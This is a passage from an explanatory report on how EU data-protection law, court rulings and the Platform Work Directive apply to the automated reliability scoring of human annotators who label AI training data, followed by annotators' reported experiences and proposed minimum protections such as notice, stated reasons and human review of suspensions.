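The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Using software to estimate an identifiable annotator's reliability fits this definition, so the annotator can ask what data the company holds about them and get a copy.

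In *Judgment in Case C-434/16* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exam answers of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant, and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data, which he had a right in principle to access. By the same reasoning, an annotator's answers to reference questions and a reviewer's notes on them should be the annotator's personal data.

The Court also held that the right of access doesn't extend to the exam questions, so a company can probably disclose an annotator's answers and score without revealing its reference questions. A candidate also can't use the right to correct personal data to change a wrong answer. But they could use it if the examiners had mixed up two scripts, and an annotator should likewise be able to correct a score that a company calculated from someone else's labels.

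A more recent ruling concerns pseudonyms. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice made three points that matter for human feedback:

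- A personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so a regulator doesn't have to analyse its content or effects to show that it relates to them.
- Data with pseudonyms may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people, but not for one that can't.
- The organisation that collects the data has to tell people who will receive it, even if the recipient won't be able to identify them.

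The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words, so the ruling also matters for private companies. A vendor that knows its annotators' names would therefore have to tell them that it passes their labels to an AI company, even if it first replaces every name with a code.

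The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The sequential test described earlier can flag someone after four wrong answers. If software then closed the account, the annotator would probably lose their income without anyone having looked at their work. The law allows such decisions in some cases, for example when they are necessary for a contract or the annotator has explicitly agreed. Even then, the annotator can contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

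A vendor that calculates the score and leaves the decision to its client may still be subject to these rules. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers platforms that organise paid work at a client's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them, even if the work takes place entirely online. A vendor that recruits annotators over the internet and scores them with software appears to be covered, but a company that hires annotators directly for its own models may not be, because no outside client has requested the work.

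Its rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees:

| Subject | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|
| Notice before recruitment | Tell candidates about automated systems used to select them |
| Notice at work | Explain by the first working day what it monitors, which factors affect automated decisions and how much each one counts |
| Suspension or dismissal | Have a human being take the decision |
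| Reasons | Give written reasons, no later than the day the decision takes effect, for closing an account or refusing payment |
| Review | Answer a request for review in writing within two weeks |
| Ratings | Let people take their ratings and reviews to another platform |

Article 7 also limits what an audit can look for, because it bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's emotional or psychological state, or to infer their political opinions, religious beliefs or health. A vendor could not use software to estimate which annotators are under stress, so testing whether stress changes people's labels would require comparing group averages. Sorting annotators into camps by their labels on abortion or immigration would also be risky. Calculating persistent disagreement, τ, for the whole pool would be safer because the result doesn't place any individual in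 a camp.

Other rules limit how platforms can look for cheating. A platform that suspects one person of running several accounts may not identify them by comparing their face with a database of stored faces. Platforms must also give annotators a private way to contact one another, and may not monitor those conversations, even to check whether annotators are discussing reference questions.

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch reported in *EU* (2026) that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania had also implemented the directive by the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays a report by the news site EUobserver.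 The European Commission can take late countries to court, but people generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until it is in national law.

The EU's AI Act will also require documentation and human oversight for AI systems that evaluate workers' performance or assign tasks based on their behaviour, because it classes these systems as high-risk. The EU has delayed these rules until December 2027, and they may not apply to every reliability estimate. A fitted model that predicts each annotator's errors could count as an AI system, while a simple percentage of correct answers probably would not.

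### Who these laws protect

Whether EU law protects an annotator depends more on location than on the kind of contract. If a company established in the EU scores annotators as part of its activities there, the GDPR applies wherever the annotators live. If the company is outside the EU, the GDPR can still protect annotators in the EU whose behaviour the company monitors. The Platform Work Directive covers only work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

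Suppose an American company with no EU office had used an online vendor in December 2026 to hire annotators in the five countries where Community Alignment recruited its own. The annotators' rights would have depended on their country, even if they all did the same work and received the same scores. Those in Italy would have had rights under both the GDPR and the new national law on platform work. Those in France would have had the GDPR but not yet the directive's protections. Those in the United States, Brazil and India would normally have had neither, though local laws might have helped.

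Subcontracting makes it harder for annotators to know who has scored them. The directive requires countries to give people hired through an intermediary the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. Once France passes its law, this will help a French annotator who works for a local subcontractor, but it won't help an annotator in Kenya or the Philippines.

Research ethics rules also leave many annotators unprotected. In the United States, ethics boards review most university research on people, and Shmueli and colleagues explain that collecting worker IDs is enough to require an initial review. But the rules don't cover research in industry, and academics often overlook them. Of 703 papers using crowdworkers that appeared at leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, only 14 mentioned an ethics board.

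### What annotators report

Much of the evidence on how people experience these scores comes from Mechanical Turk. Buyers there can reject a person's work without paying for it. Each rejection lowers the person's approval rate, which is the share of their past work that buyers accepted, and many buyers use this rate to decide who may take a task.

Suppose an annotator has 500 approved tasks and no rejections, and then one buyer wrongly rejects a batch of 50. Their approval rate falls from 100 to 91 percent. If most buyers require 95 percent, the annotator needs 450 more approvals in a row to reach that again, and must get them from buyers who accept a lower rate. The approval rate doesn't show whether the work was careless, the instructions were unclear or the buyer was dishonest.

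According to the literature that Díaz and colleagues review, annotators have few ways to object. Some platforms let buyers keep and use work they have rejected, and buyers can block people who send them feedback. Some people reported that Amazon had suspended their accounts after they criticised the company. In response, annotators and researchers built tools such as Turkopticon, a browser extension for rating buyers.

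In 2016, Xia and colleagues surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers about privacy. Respondents described buyers who built profiles of them or used their data for purposes they hadn't agreed to, as well as scams and stalking. These are self-reports, and the survey wasn't designed to measure how common such problems are. It was also open only to workers with an approval rate of at least 95 percent, so it probably missed many of those most hurt by rejections.

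Recent figures cover platform work in general, most of which isn't annotation. Europinione cites a finding by Eurofound, an EU research agency, that more than 40 percent of platform workers report problems such as intrusive surveillance and limited autonomy.

Amazon's reply to Lease made Mechanical Turk workers largely responsible for protecting their own privacy. Educating workers may help them decide what to post in a product review, but it doesn't stop a requester from publishing their worker IDs. Shmueli and colleagues also point out that when workers contact a researcher through Mechanical Turk, the researcher receives their email address, so workers who dispute a rejection give up some of their anonymity.

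### Minimum terms for annotators

A company can offer the directive's main protections to all its annotators, wherever they live. Most of these protections also make the audit more accurate, because annotators know things about the task that aren't reflected in the scores.

Before annotators start, the company should tell them which reliability estimates it calculates, what data it uses, who receives the results and when it deletes the codes. It should also explain whether a score can affect their pay or access to work. Xia and colleagues recommend a separate privacy policy for each task, which would give annotators this information before they accept the task. The company can disclose that the work contains reference questions and repeated items without revealing which ones they are.

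An annotator who receives a bad score should get reasons specific enough to respond to. For example, they could be told, "You answered 10 of 15 reference questions correctly, and the threshold is 11. With so few questions, your true accuracy could be anywhere from 42 to 85 percent. Three of your five mistakes were on medical questions." The annotator could then reply that the medical instructions were confusing, which they could not do if told only that their work was "low quality."

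Before the company suspends an annotator or withholds their pay, a person should read some of the annotator's ordinary labels, since nearly half of those flagged may be good annotators. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the score and should check whether the mistakes fall on one topic.

The annotator should then be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision and get a written answer within two weeks. The appeal should go through the platform under the annotator's pseudonym, so that it doesn't reveal their email address. For the appeal to be meaningful, the company may have to show the annotator the questions they got wrong. It would then have to replace those questions, but if everyone sees the same 15, replacing them takes at most about 15 hours of expert time, however many people appeal.

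If the company keeps an annotator's labels for training, it should pay for them, whatever the outcome of the appeal. If an appeal uncovers a wrong answer key or a faulty instruction, the company should recalculate the scores of every annotator affected by the error, including those who didn't appeal.
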